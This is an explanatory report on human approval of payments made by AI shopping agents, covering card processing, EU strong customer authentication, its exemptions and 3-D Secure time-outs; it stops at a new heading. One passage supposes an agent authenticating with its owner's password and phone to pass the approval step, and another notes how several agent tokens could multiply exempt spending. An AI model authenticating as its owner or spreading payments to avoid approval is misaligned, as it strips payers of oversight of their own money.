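# Human approval of payments made by AI agents: time limits, defaults and approval fatigue

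## How a payment is approved, and where an AI agent enters

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a shop's ordering system. When the task is shopping, those steps can now include the payment. The UK Treasury's *Modernising payment services consultation* of July 2026 describes agents that find and compare products, start the purchase and complete the payment. EMVCo (2025), which writes the card industry's technical specifications, describes agents as new actors that can start a transaction without the consumer's direct involvement.

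A person who gives an AI agent a way to pay usually keeps some control over it, either by approving a payment when the agent is ready to make it or by setting limits beforehand and letting the agent pay within them. Banks and card companies built the systems behind both kinds of control mainly for people who do their own shopping and are therefore looking at the screen when a request for approval appears. An agent can reach the checkout while the person is asleep, in a meeting, or working through a dozen other requests from the same agent. What happens to the payment then depends on how long the system waits for an answer and what it does if the person doesn't give one.

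### One card purchase, from checkout to settlement

A shopper buys two concert tickets on a ticket seller's website and pays 460 dollars by card. The shopper is the payer, the person or business whose money is being spent, and the ticket seller is the merchant. The merchant has a contract with an acquirer, a bank or other firm that processes its card payments. The payer's card comes from an issuer, usually a bank. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules for everyone else. The network typically has contracts with issuers and acquirers but not with payers or merchants, according to the UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025). A payer who wants to dispute a charge therefore goes to the issuer.

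The same regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes the payment step by step. When the shopper presses the button to pay, software called a payment gateway captures the card details and sends them to the acquirer. The acquirer forwards an authorisation request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks, among other things, that the account holds enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen, and then approves or declines the payment. The regulator's short guide *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card?* notes that the issuer may also ask for additional authentication before it decides. The issuer's decision is sent back along the same route, and the sale goes ahead if the payment is approved.

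No money has moved between the banks at this point. The issuer has commonly placed a hold on part of the payer's balance, as Silicon Canals explains, and the merchant relies on the approval. The acquirer sends the network batches of its merchants' transactions periodically through the day. In clearing, issuers and acquirers exchange data on those transactions and establish who owes what. In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer and debits the payer's account, and the acquirer credits the merchant, generally one to several days after the sale. The ticket seller may receive its money on Thursday for a sale on Monday, but the purchase was easiest to stop on Monday, before the issuer responded.

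### Consent, authentication and authorisation

People often use one word for three different parts of approving a payment. Consent is the payer's agreement to pay. Authentication is the check that the person agreeing really is the payer. Authorisation is the issuer's decision to accept or decline the payment. One can occur without another, even when no agent is involved. The issuer may authorise a payment made by a thief with a stolen card number, although the payer never consented to it. A payer may also consent and prove who they are, only for the issuer to decline the payment because the account is empty.

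The law and the card industry use "authorised" differently. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. In the card industry, the issuer authorises a payment, so a payment that is unauthorised in law is often one that the issuer authorised.

For a person at a checkout the distinction hardly shows. In the Payment Systems Regulator's account, authentication serves to establish both that the cardholder is the legitimate user of the card and that he or she has consented to the transfer. One act, such as entering a PIN, does for both. (For many electronic payments European and UK rules ask for two independent elements of proof, but the payer still supplies them in one sitting.)

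With an agent, the proof of identity and the agreement to a particular purchase can happen months apart. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes a set-up in which the consumer authenticates once, when first connecting the agent, and the agent then decides what to buy and triggers the payment. According to the article, whether that is enough for the regulator depends on substance as well as form. For example, a fingerprint scan in March is good evidence of who connected the agent, but not that the same person wants a particular pair of tickets in November.

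The directive does, however, allow consent in advance. A payer can consent to a series of payments, and can give that consent through the merchant, in whatever form the payer and the payment provider have agreed. The payer can also withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable, but an agent that shops quickly leaves little time to do so.

### An agent, two tickets and 500 dollars

In a BetaKit article sponsored by Mastercard, Amisha Parikh, a vice-president for security solutions at Mastercard in Canada, gave the example of a buyer who is in a meeting when tickets go on sale. The buyer has told an agent to get two seats for a Toronto show, on certain dates and in certain sections, for at most 500 dollars. The agent may choose among seats that fit, but may not substitute a more expensive show in another city. Parikh calls this "human-led, but agent-executed", which could describe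 at least three arrangements.

The payer may approve each purchase. The agent finds two seats at 460 dollars, puts them in the basket and stops until the payer confirms. Customers of the American retailer Target can assemble a basket inside ChatGPT or buy through Google's Gemini, but Target says they confirm the purchase themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*. Only this arrangement lets the payer see the actual seats and price before agreeing. But this payer sent an agent because they are in a meeting, and good seats may sell before they can reply. A payer who gets many such requests may also stop reading them properly, which is known as approval fatigue.

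Alternatively, the payer may approve only the exceptions. If the seats cost 460 dollars, the agent pays. If booking fees bring the total to 540 dollars, or only the upper balcony is left, the agent makes an extra request for approval, called a step-up. This spares the payer most of the interruptions, provided that the software can recognise an exception. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), imagines an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. In that case, an exception is a mismatch between two documents. The firm also imagines an agent that books the cheapest journey that meets a set of preferences. That agent has to interpret the preferences before it can check a journey against them.

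In the remaining arrangement, the agent pays without asking, within limits the payer set earlier. A recorded permission of this kind is called a mandate. Amazon's shopping assistant can already buy an item when its price falls to a level the customer has chosen. It uses the customer's default card and address, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel, ConsumerAffairs reports. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons point out that a user who grants an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically approved any single payment, so it is less clear which payments would count as unauthorised.

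It then matters a great deal whether anyone other than the agent can check the limits. An issuer that knows about the 500-dollar cap can compare a charge with it, but cannot tell whether the seats are in the front stalls or the upper balcony. This is because merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains. EMVCo is planning a set of "Intent Services" through which they could register and look up that information. Mastercard already attaches a tool called Verifiable Intent to payments on its own agent service, which merchants can use to check a basket against the customer's instruction, according to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*. Without such a record, the price cap is about the only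 part of the instruction that an issuer could enforce, and the payer depends on the agent for the rest.

### Fail-safe defaults

All these arrangements need a rule for when nobody gives a clear answer, for example because the payer's phone is off, the issuer's computers are down, or the agent cannot tell whether a booking fee counts towards the budget. The classic guidance comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should deny access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met.

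They argue that the designers of a large system will overlook some cases. If the rules list what is allowed, an overlooked case is refused, and whoever meets the refusal soon finds the fault. If the rules list what is forbidden, the overlooked case goes through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose the ticket agent's instructions forbid only resale sites and totals above 500 dollars. The agent could then add 30 dollars of ticket insurance to a 460-dollar order, and the payer may discover it on a statement weeks later, or never. If the instructions instead permit only two seats for that show, the agent can't add the insurance. It may also refuse to pay a compulsory booking fee, but the payer will soon hear about that.

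Engineers say a system fails closed if it stops an action when it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. A default-deny design also fails closed when the payer doesn't respond, so a payment goes through only if the payer approves it. If the payer never sees the request on their phone, the agent buys no tickets. Amazon's cancellation window has the opposite default, because once the assistant has placed the order, the purchase stands unless the customer cancels it.

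Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Approval of a payment is a prescript. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access for authority, and were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. An agent with a standing budget relies on such a remembered result. If a friend gives the payer two tickets on Tuesday, the agent's permission to buy two more on Wednesday is out of date, and somebody has to withdraw it.

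Saltzer and Schroeder called refusal the safe outcome, and for confidential files it mostly is. Refusing or delaying a payment, however, can mean that the payer misses a concert that sells out while the agent waits, or that the merchant loses a sale to a willing customer. Payment firms therefore have a commercial reason, which keepers of confidential files lack, to let some doubtful payments through. The principle is a good guide to which error will be noticed sooner, but not to which does more harm, and that may differ between a 20-dollar grocery order and a 5,000-dollar invoice.

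### How far agent payments had come by late 2026

Agent payments were in small-scale commercial use by late 2025. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts on 30 October 2025 that the company's network had carried its first agent transaction that quarter (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). U.S. Bank and Citibank cardholders could already use the service, Agent Pay, and Mastercard planned to extend it to its other US issuers in November and worldwide in early 2026. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, in March 2026 Visa launched its Agentic Ready programme, with the UK and Europe in the first phase, and the payments company Stripe launched a protocol for payments by autonomous software. By July, Mastercard (2026) was describing live agent transactions around the world.

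A year after announcing that first transaction, Miebach still said the market was in its "early days". The Paypers reported from Mastercard's third-quarter results call that the numbers were rising week on week but were not yet significant overall. Devin Corr, Mastercard's head of investor relations, also described the activity as early and not yet material at a UBS conference in early December. Corr said most issuers were ready, but merchants could block agents before they reached a website, MarketBeat reported. Mastercard has a strong incentive to promote this market, which makes its modest description easier to believe.

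Estimates of how many consumers would let an agent pay vary with the question asked. The research firm Gartner asked 322 US consumers in January 2026 about letting AI make purchase decisions. Willingness was highest, at 11 percent, in lower-stakes categories such as household supplies, according to IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026). The trade publication PYMNTS reported in October 2026 that 37 percent of consumers would let agents authorise payments. *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy*, which PYMNTS published the same month, reported that 24 percent would let an agent shop and buy for them. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*, which it published in December, reported that only 6 percent would let an agent make a purchase on its own.

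In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans for the marketing agency Croud, 69 percent said they would let AI buy something without seeking approval for the individual transaction. ConsumerAffairs cautions that Croud commissioned the survey itself and disclosed neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error. The payments company Adyen says almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop and pay for them, according to The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them*. However, the only exact percentage in the article, 49, covers people aged 28 to 43.

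Wording probably explains much of the spread in these figures. Letting an agent buy "something", perhaps washing powder, concedes much less than handing over the purchase decision. None of the figures separates agents with a 500-dollar cap from agents without one, so they are weak evidence about the arrangements that payment firms are building. People do seem to care about control. PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* reports that most of the 2,299 US adults surveyed in late 2025 had some interest in delegating purchases and financial tasks, but that near the checkout their confidence relied on being able to approve, reverse or override what the agent did.

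People may not feel able to use that control. The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026, and 43 percent said they lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request was legitimate. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, although 68 percent used an agent at least once a week (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*).

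## What strong customer authentication requires

Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires a payment provider, such as a card issuer, to check with two independent kinds of proof that the person behind a payment is the payer. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, this rule, which legislators wrote with people in mind, largely determines whether a payer hears about an agent's purchase before the money is sent. Article 97 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires SCA when a payer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud, such as giving a merchant permission to take future payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), most of which has applied since September 2019, sets out the technical detail. The UK retained the requirement, as the law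 firm Ashurst notes, but the sums and percentages below are the EU's.

### Two proofs and a code

The proofs, called elements, come in three kinds. Knowledge is something only the payer knows, such as a password. Possession is something only the payer has, such as a particular phone. Inherence is something the payer is, which in practice means a fingerprint or a face. The provider has to check elements of at least two kinds, so a password and a PIN together are not enough.

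The elements must also be independent, so that stealing one does not help a thief get the other. This is harder to ensure on a phone, because the same device may display the payment, hold the secret key that proves possession and read the fingerprint. The Commission therefore requires providers to run the sensitive software in a separate secure area of the device, check that nobody has altered it, and limit the damage if somebody has.

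Once the system has verified both elements, it generates an authentication code, which the provider accepts only once. In a banking app, the payer usually doesn't see the code. It must be impossible to forge, and nobody should be able to use it to work out the payer's elements or the next code.

Providers may allow at most five consecutive failed authentication attempts within a given period before they block further attempts, temporarily or permanently. They must warn the payer before a permanent block, and they must not reveal which element was wrong. An agent that retries automatically could use up its owner's attempts in a few seconds, whereas a person who has mistyped a code twice will probably look for the right one.

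The rules also limit how long a payer who has logged in to an account online may be inactive. The maximum is five minutes, which protects a banking session left unattended. This limit does not apply to how long a request to approve a payment may wait for an answer.

### When 80 euros becomes 85

For a remote payment, the provider must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee. This requirement, called dynamic linking, protects the payer from, for example, malicious software that redirects an approved payment to someone else's account.

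Suppose an agent fills a basket at an online shop and the payer approves 80 euros. If the price of one item rises before the agent completes the order and the total becomes 85 euros, the approval is void, and the agent has to ask again or take something out of the basket. On a strict reading, the approval is also void if the agent finds a voucher and the total drops to 75 euros. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the technical standards, and its answer to an industry question about them, *Dynamic linking*, requires the final amount to be the same as the approved one whenever the exact amount is known in advance.

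The exact price of a grocery order is often unknown in advance, because the shop still has to weigh the fruit and replace items that have run out. The European Banking Federation, which had put the question to the EBA, argued that a second authentication would add no security in such cases and would be unworkable, since staff may pick the order at four in the morning. The EBA disagreed. If the final amount is higher than the one the payer agreed to, the issuer must authenticate the payer again for the new amount or decline the payment. If it is equal or lower, the approval stands. When the bill comes to 85 euros, a payer who approved 80 would therefore have to authenticate again for the payment to go through, but one who agreed to a maximum of 90 would not.

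That gives the designer of a shopping agent a reason to ask the payer to approve more than the expected price. A ceiling of 90 euros avoids one interruption and a ceiling of 150 avoids nearly all of them, but the payer has then approved a sum that is a poor guide to what the shopping should cost.

### Payments that can skip authentication

The Commission exempted several kinds of payment, but providers do not have to use the exemptions. An issuer may still ask the payer to authenticate a payment that qualifies. The merchant's provider can also claim some of the exemptions, as the EBA has confirmed for low-value card payments online.

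The low-value exemption covers payments of up to 30 euros, subject to a limit on their total or number since the payer last authenticated. Under the trusted-payee exemption, the payer authenticates once to add a payee to a list held with the provider, and later payments to that payee can go through without SCA. The regulation sets no maximum amount for these payments, which makes this potentially the most generous exemption for an agent. However, listing a supermarket as a trusted payee doesn't mean the payer trusts an agent to shop there.

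For recurring payments, the payer authenticates when setting up or changing the series and when making the first payment. Later payments are exempt if they go to the same payee for the same amount. A 12-euro monthly subscription qualifies, but a weekly grocery order whose total varies does not.

The remaining exemption that matters for online shopping is transaction risk analysis, in which the provider scores each payment as it happens. It may skip SCA only if it finds no abnormal spending, unusual device or software, malware, known fraud pattern, abnormal location of the payer or high-risk location of the payee. The provider's own fraud rate must also be low enough for the size of the payment:

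| Payment of up to | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest permitted fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments of that type by the value of all its remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. An issuer with a card fraud rate of 0.05 percent can exempt a purchase of 240 euros but not one of 460 euros. No provider can use this exemption above 500 euros, and a provider that exceeds the permitted rate for two consecutive quarters must stop using it for the payments concerned.

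An agent that buys at four in the morning through a server in another country could fail the risk analysis while doing exactly what its owner asked. But after a few months of such purchases, issuers may treat the agent's habits as part of the payer's normal pattern, and an unwanted purchase that fits the pattern would look safe.

Company payments made through dedicated systems that consumers cannot use are exempt if the authorities consider those systems at least as secure as SCA. A firm's invoice-paying agent might pay through such a system. Other exemptions cover contactless payments in shops, payments at parking and transport machines, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank.

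These exceptions cover a large share of payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) found that payers authenticated about 64 percent of electronic card payments by value in 2024, but only 40 percent by number. Contactless payments in shops explain much of the difference. Among online card payments without SCA, 29 percent used transaction risk analysis and 22 percent were merchant-initiated. Providers reported another 26 percent as outside the scope of the rule. The EBA and ECB considered this figure high enough to question whether providers were applying the rule correctly.

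### Ten purchases of 25 euros

Suppose an agent makes ten separate purchases of 25 euros with one card. The payer authenticated just before the first purchase and makes no other online payments with the card, and the issuer uses only the low-value exemption. Each purchase is under 30 euros, so whether it is exempt depends on the running limit. Under Article 16 of the regulation, the exemption applies if the previous payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or, alternatively, if there have been no more than five of them. According to the EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale*, an issuer may choose either limit and should preferably keep to it.

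| Purchase | Previous total, if the issuer counts euros | Result | Previous number, if the issuer counts payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | exempt | 0 | exempt |
| 2 | €25 | exempt | 1 | exempt |
| 3 | €50 | exempt | 2 | exempt |
| 4 | €75 | exempt | 3 | exempt |
| 5 | €100 | exempt | 4 | exempt |
| 6 | €125 | **SCA due** | 5 | exempt |
| 7 | €0 | exempt | 6 | **SCA due** |
| 8 | €25 | exempt | 0 | exempt |
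| 9 | €50 | exempt | 1 | exempt |
| 10 | €75 | exempt | 2 | exempt |

The fifth purchase passes because it reaches the 100-euro limit without exceeding it, and the sixth passes the number limit for the same reason. Under either limit, the payer authenticates once and sees 25 of the 250 euros.

The EBA paraphrases the text a little more strictly, describing the exemption as available while fewer than five payments have followed the last authentication, or while their sum is below 100 euros. On that wording, the limit on number would require authentication at the sixth purchase, and the limit on amount at the fourth or fifth, depending on whether the sum includes the current purchase. The amount limit would then interrupt the payer twice in ten purchases. The EBA's *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption* requires an issuer that chooses to check both limits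 at every payment to authenticate the payer as soon as either is reached.

Failed payments need not count towards the limit, according to the EBA's *Unsuccessful authentications and declined transactions effect on the counters of cumulative amount*, so an agent that keeps retrying a broken checkout does not bring the next authentication request closer. Each payment instrument has its own counter, which the account holder shares with anyone acting for them (the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*). Two agents and their owner would therefore use up the same allowance if they all paid with the same card.

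The agents might not use the same card, however. A network can issue a token, a substitute card number for use on one device or service. For contactless payments, the EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* treats a physical card and its token as separate instruments with separate counters. If regulators took the same view of tokens issued to agents, a payer's four agents could make 20 purchases of 25 euros, 500 euros in all, before any amount counter required authentication. The payer would probably have authenticated each token at the start, since adding a card to a digital wallet already requires SCA, according to Finextra's *EBA clarifies the application of strong customer authentication requirements to digital wallets*.

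The agent could also put all ten items in one basket. When a single basket leads to a batch of payments, the EBA applies the rule that one code covers the total and the named payees. The payer then gets one request for 250 euros, which interrupts them no more than the single request for 25 euros and is much more informative.

### Payments that the merchant starts

SCA applies to payments that the payer initiates. A gym that charges a member's card each month initiates those payments itself, and the member does not confirm each one. Most card payments count as initiated by the payer, even though they pass through the merchant. A department of the European Commission described the exception for merchant-initiated payments in the EBA's *Applicability of SCA to ‘card payments initiated by the payee only’*. The payer must have given the merchant a mandate, based on an agreement with that merchant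 for goods or services, and the individual payment must not need any specific action by the payer to trigger it. A payer who sets up the mandate remotely must authenticate when doing so. Payments can also qualify if their timing is irregular or their amount varies, under the EBA's *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount*. Both answers are unofficial opinions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the directive definitively.

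If agents' purchases counted as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), the payer would not have to be available to approve them. Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that they generally do not count. Berryman was interpreting the version of the new Payment Services Regulation that the Council of the EU adopted in late October 2026. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026).

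The new regulation defines a merchant-initiated transaction, which the current directive does not. Berryman's test is who triggers the payment, and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered it, so the payment is not merchant-initiated. The definition also requires the customer to give a mandate to the payee, but the customer usually gives it to the agent. Labelling the payment as merchant-initiated in the card message does not change this, because the label is only the sender's description. The customer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, which requires SCA if the customer sets it up remotely and the payment provider takes part.

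This is one practitioner's reading of a law that is not yet in force, but the Commission department's answers under the current directive support the same reading, since telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes looks very much like a specific action by the payer. A purchase triggered by a price is harder to classify. Suppose a customer tells a shop's own assistant to buy a coffee machine if its price falls below 80 euros, as Amazon's customers can. The customer gives the mandate to the merchant, and a price cut triggers the payment, perhaps weeks later. The industry federation that asked about irregular payments gave a comparable example, a prepaid phone account that tops itself up when the balance runs low. The Commission department replied with the general condition and did not rule on the examples. The coffee machine should arguably be treated differently, because the customer asked for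 that specific purchase and left only the date open.

### Fraud with and without SCA

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to 4.2 billion euros in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before. Card fraud accounted for 1.3 billion euros, or 0.033 percent of the value of card payments. The EBA and ECB found that card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it when both providers were in the EEA. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, where SCA may not be compulsory, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

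The EBA and ECB conclude that SCA has helped reduce fraud, and it very likely has. The size of the effect is harder to determine, because providers do not choose at random which payments to authenticate, so comparing fraud rates with and without SCA can mislead. For credit transfers, fraud rates were higher with SCA than without it. The report explains that providers tend to authenticate larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where there is little for criminals to steal.

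Selection also affects the card figures, though it is hard to tell in which direction. Risk analysis exempts safe-looking payments from SCA, which should lower the fraud rate in the group without SCA, yet that group had the higher rate. But the group also includes payments that providers reported, perhaps wrongly, as out of scope, and criminals may target purchases that are likely to be exempt. Fraud rates for online card payments without SCA ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 percent, depending on the reason for skipping it. To isolate the effect of SCA, an issuer would have to apply it to a random half of a set of similar payments.

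The figures also stop at the end of 2024, before Mastercard's network had carried its first agent transaction. They include fraud in which a criminal persuades the payer to approve the payment, which SCA can do little about. Such manipulation made up more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers. In a press release on the report, the EBA (2025) described SCA as still effective against the fraud it was designed for, but called for new measures against manipulation. A deceived payer can still pass SCA because the phone and fingerprint are the right ones. The same is true of a payer whose agent has described a purchase wrongly or mistaken a fake shop for a real one.

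### Whether an agent can satisfy the rule

An agent has no face or fingerprint, but strong customer authentication requires only two of the three elements. A careless payer could supply the other two by telling the agent a password and giving it access to the phone that receives the codes. The agent could then produce a code that the issuer's computers accept.

It would be difficult to call it compliance if an agent authenticated with the payer's credentials. Providers must guard against unauthorised parties learning the payer's knowledge elements or using the possession elements. *Agentic AI in payments* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the purpose of SCA as establishing that the customer is making the transaction, from what the customer knows, has or is. Dynamic linking also requires the payer to be aware of the amount and the payee, which the payer is not if only the agent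 has read them. Banks already let authorised people use someone else's account, but a bank can authenticate those people in their own right, and the regulation has no equivalent for software. That difference also weakens the argument that the payer should be taken to know what the agent knows, as often happens when a person appoints a human representative.

Lawyers have not settled how SCA applies to AI agents. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) lists SCA among the open questions for agent payments in Europe. Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* quotes Pinsent Masons, which considers the requirements poorly suited to autonomous agents that make many transactions and expects new rules on consent. Ashurst's reading is that SCA is currently required when an agent initiates a payment for a payer or sets up a mandate for merchant-initiated payments.

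An agent in Europe can therefore either prepare a payment for the payer to authenticate or make only payments that need no authentication. Taylor Wessing thinks a contract could allow the payer to consent in advance to a series of agent payments. The payer would still have to authenticate each payment that no exemption covers.

Even when authentication works perfectly, it does not settle what the agent may do. A fingerprint identifies the payer, and the authentication code is tied to an amount and a payee. If the agent buys the wrong concert seats from the same seller at the approved price, the code is still valid. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that providers must work out whether they can keep payments consistent with the payer's instructions. PYMNTS reported that card messages do not routinely carry those instructions.

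SCA establishes more than who approved a payment. Dynamic linking ties the approval to an amount and a payee, so an agent cannot use an approval for 80 euros at one shop to spend 85 there or 80 somewhere else. For a single purchase, the price and the shop are much of what a payer cares about. But dynamic linking protects only the payments that the payer authenticates. In the example of the ten purchases, it covered one payment of 25 euros. The issuer did not show the payer an amount or a payee for the other 225 euros, so only the agent's own settings, the issuer's card controls or the merchant could limit that spending.

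## The card approval request and its time limit

When an issuer wants the payer to authenticate an online card purchase, it normally asks through 3-D Secure (3DS), a protocol that connects the merchant, the card network and the issuer during checkout. Authentication comes before authorisation, so if the payer doesn't answer, the merchant usually never asks the issuer for the money. An ordinary request expires after about ten minutes. With decoupled authentication, the merchant can instead agree to wait between a minute and a week, which gives an agent's owner time to respond if they are asleep or in a meeting.

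### From the merchant's request to the issuer's answer

Suppose the agent with the 500-dollar limit has found two seats at 460 dollars and presses the button to pay. The ticket seller's software first gathers information about the purchase and the device. *How it works*, a merchant guide from the payments company PXP, describes an optional check in which the merchant loads a hidden browser frame so that the card issuer can recognise the device. If the issuer does not reply within ten seconds, the merchant continues without the reply.

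The merchant's 3DS server then sends the issuer an authentication request containing the card number, the amount and details of the customer and the browser. The request passes through the card network's directory server to the issuer's access control server. The issuer uses that server to assess the risk of fraud and decide whether it needs a response from the payer. According to PXP, the assessment uses more than 100 pieces of data, including the device, the cardholder's past behaviour and the merchant's risk profile.

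If the risk looks low, the issuer completes the authentication from that data alone, in under a second. The industry calls this the frictionless flow, and the payer sees nothing. Otherwise the issuer requires a challenge, which the payer has to respond to. A new device, an unusual pattern of purchases or a legal requirement such as SCA can also lead to a challenge. An agent that shops from a distant server may therefore trigger more challenges than its owner would, and at times when the owner is less likely to be looking at a screen.

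For a challenge, the merchant opens a window on the checkout page and hands control of it to the issuer. The payer enters a code there or confirms the payment in a banking app. The issuer's server sends the result to the merchant's 3DS server, which acknowledges it. If the payer passed the challenge, the merchant attaches the issuer's proof of authentication to an authorisation request, and the purchase then proceeds like any other card payment.

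The issuer reports its decisions with one-letter status codes. *3DS 2.x Reference*, a guide for developers, lists eight of them:

| Status | Meaning | What the merchant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Authentication succeeded | Request authorisation |
| A | The issuer did not authenticate the payer but supplies proof of an attempt | Usually request authorisation; PXP counts this as a success |
| N | The payer did not pass authentication | Stop, or offer another way to pay |
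| U | A technical or other problem prevented authentication | Try again later, or offer another way to pay |
| R | The issuer rejects the authentication | Do not request authorisation |
| C | The issuer requires a challenge | Open the challenge window |
| D | The issuer will use decoupled authentication | Wait for the result |
| I | For information only: the issuer has noted the merchant's preference about a challenge | Continue without a challenge |

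The difference between N and R matters to a payer who relies on an unanswered request being refused. PXP's merchants cannot go on to authorisation after a rejection (R). After a failed authentication (N), PXP only advises them not to, because the merchant would remain liable for fraud, whereas a successful authentication normally shifts that liability to the issuer. A merchant willing to take the risk could still send the payment to the issuer for approval, though in Europe the issuer would have to decline it unless an exemption applied. In practice, 3DS is default-deny largely because merchants want to avoid fraud losses and issuers have rules to follow, and less because the protocol blocks the payment.

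### The ten-minute limit

The payment processor Global Payments says a challenge screen stays in the customer's browser for at most ten minutes. PXP uses the same limit and has merchants treat the challenge as unsuccessful if no response arrives in that time.

However, more than one party enforces a time limit. According to Sekuritance's *3.4 Challenge Flow*, the merchant has 30 seconds to start the challenge after receiving the issuer's answer, and each interaction in the challenge window then has its own ten-minute limit. A payer who mistypes a code in the ninth minute may therefore get another ten minutes. For purchases in the merchant's own app, the app sets the limit. EMVCo requires at least five minutes and American Express recommends ten, according to Netcetera's *Scheme Specific 3DS SDK Requirements*.

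The result codes reflect these separate time limits. CardinalCommerce's *Transaction Status Reason Values* includes code 14 for a time-out at the issuer's server. Its companion list, *Challenge Cancel Values*, has code 08 for a time-out in the 3DS software inside the merchant's app, and code 05 for a challenge whose first message never reached the issuer. With code 05, the payer probably never saw a request.

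*3DS2*, a test guide from La Banque Postale's payment service in France, explains how merchants can simulate a payer who doesn't respond. The tester starts a payment of 9.90 euros with a dummy card, enters nothing and waits. In the sample response, the service created the payment at 14:48:42 and reported the outcome at 14:59:00. The response gives the reason as "Challenge timeout" and marks the authentication as failed, the payment as refused and the order as unpaid. The authorisation date and number fields are empty because the payment never reached authorisation.

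The word "refused" could mislead an agent here, since the payer has not refused anything. PXP records a time-out as an error, with code 04, and a cancellation by the customer as a failure, with code 05. In CardinalCommerce's list of cancel values, however, a cancellation is 01, and 05 means that the challenge never reached the issuer. An agent therefore needs to know whose codes it is reading before it can tell whether its owner refused the payment or did not respond.

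After a time-out, PXP suggests that the merchant let the customer try again or pay another way. This is sensible when the customer is at the checkout and has been looking for their phone. An agent that follows the same advice sends a second request to someone who has not seen the first. Issuers can stop repeated requests, and CardinalCommerce lists reason codes for a card that exceeds the authentication frequency limit (04) and for too many challenges (19).

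### Typing a code or confirming in a banking app

If the issuer texts the payer a one-time code, somebody has to type it into the issuer's window on the checkout page. When an agent has that page open on a remote server, the payer must either take over the browser or give the agent the code. Giving the agent the code is hard to reconcile with the European rules.

Confirmation in a banking app avoids the problem, because the customer deals with the issuer directly. The industry calls this out-of-band authentication. Visa prescribes the wording of the instructions on the checkout page, which name the merchant and the amount and ask the customer to open the issuer's app, then return to the page and tap "Complete". Visa also strongly recommends that the issuer send a push notification at the same time, so the customer doesn't have to find the right screen in the app.

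Customers can miss the final tap even when no agent is involved. Odom (2026), who chairs EMVCo's working group on 3DS, explains in *EMV® 3-D Secure* that a cardholder may approve the payment in the app but miss the button on the checkout page, so the transaction times out. Some merchants and issuers had reported lower success rates for purchases that began in a phone's browser, and a main cause was that the customer was using a banking app on the same phone. The issuer then reported a time-out, or the merchant never learned of the approval, so a payment the customer had approved looked like one they had ignored.

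EMVCo recommends that the issuer take the result straight from the banking app and send it to the merchant without waiting for the customer to tap the button, which would suit agents well. If the issuer does wait, the agent could tap the button itself, and this seems harmless because the button doesn't approve anything. Customers sometimes tap it too early, and Visa recommends that the issuer then show a screen telling them to go to the app first.

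In newer versions of the protocol, the phone can switch automatically between the shop's app and the banking app. EMVCo requires both apps to be on the same device for this, so it doesn't work when the agent shops from a server. Odom also suggests a countdown timer showing how long the customer has left, but if the issuer puts it on the checkout page, only the agent will see it. The payer needs the notification to show the deadline, the merchant and the amount.

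### How many people complete a challenge

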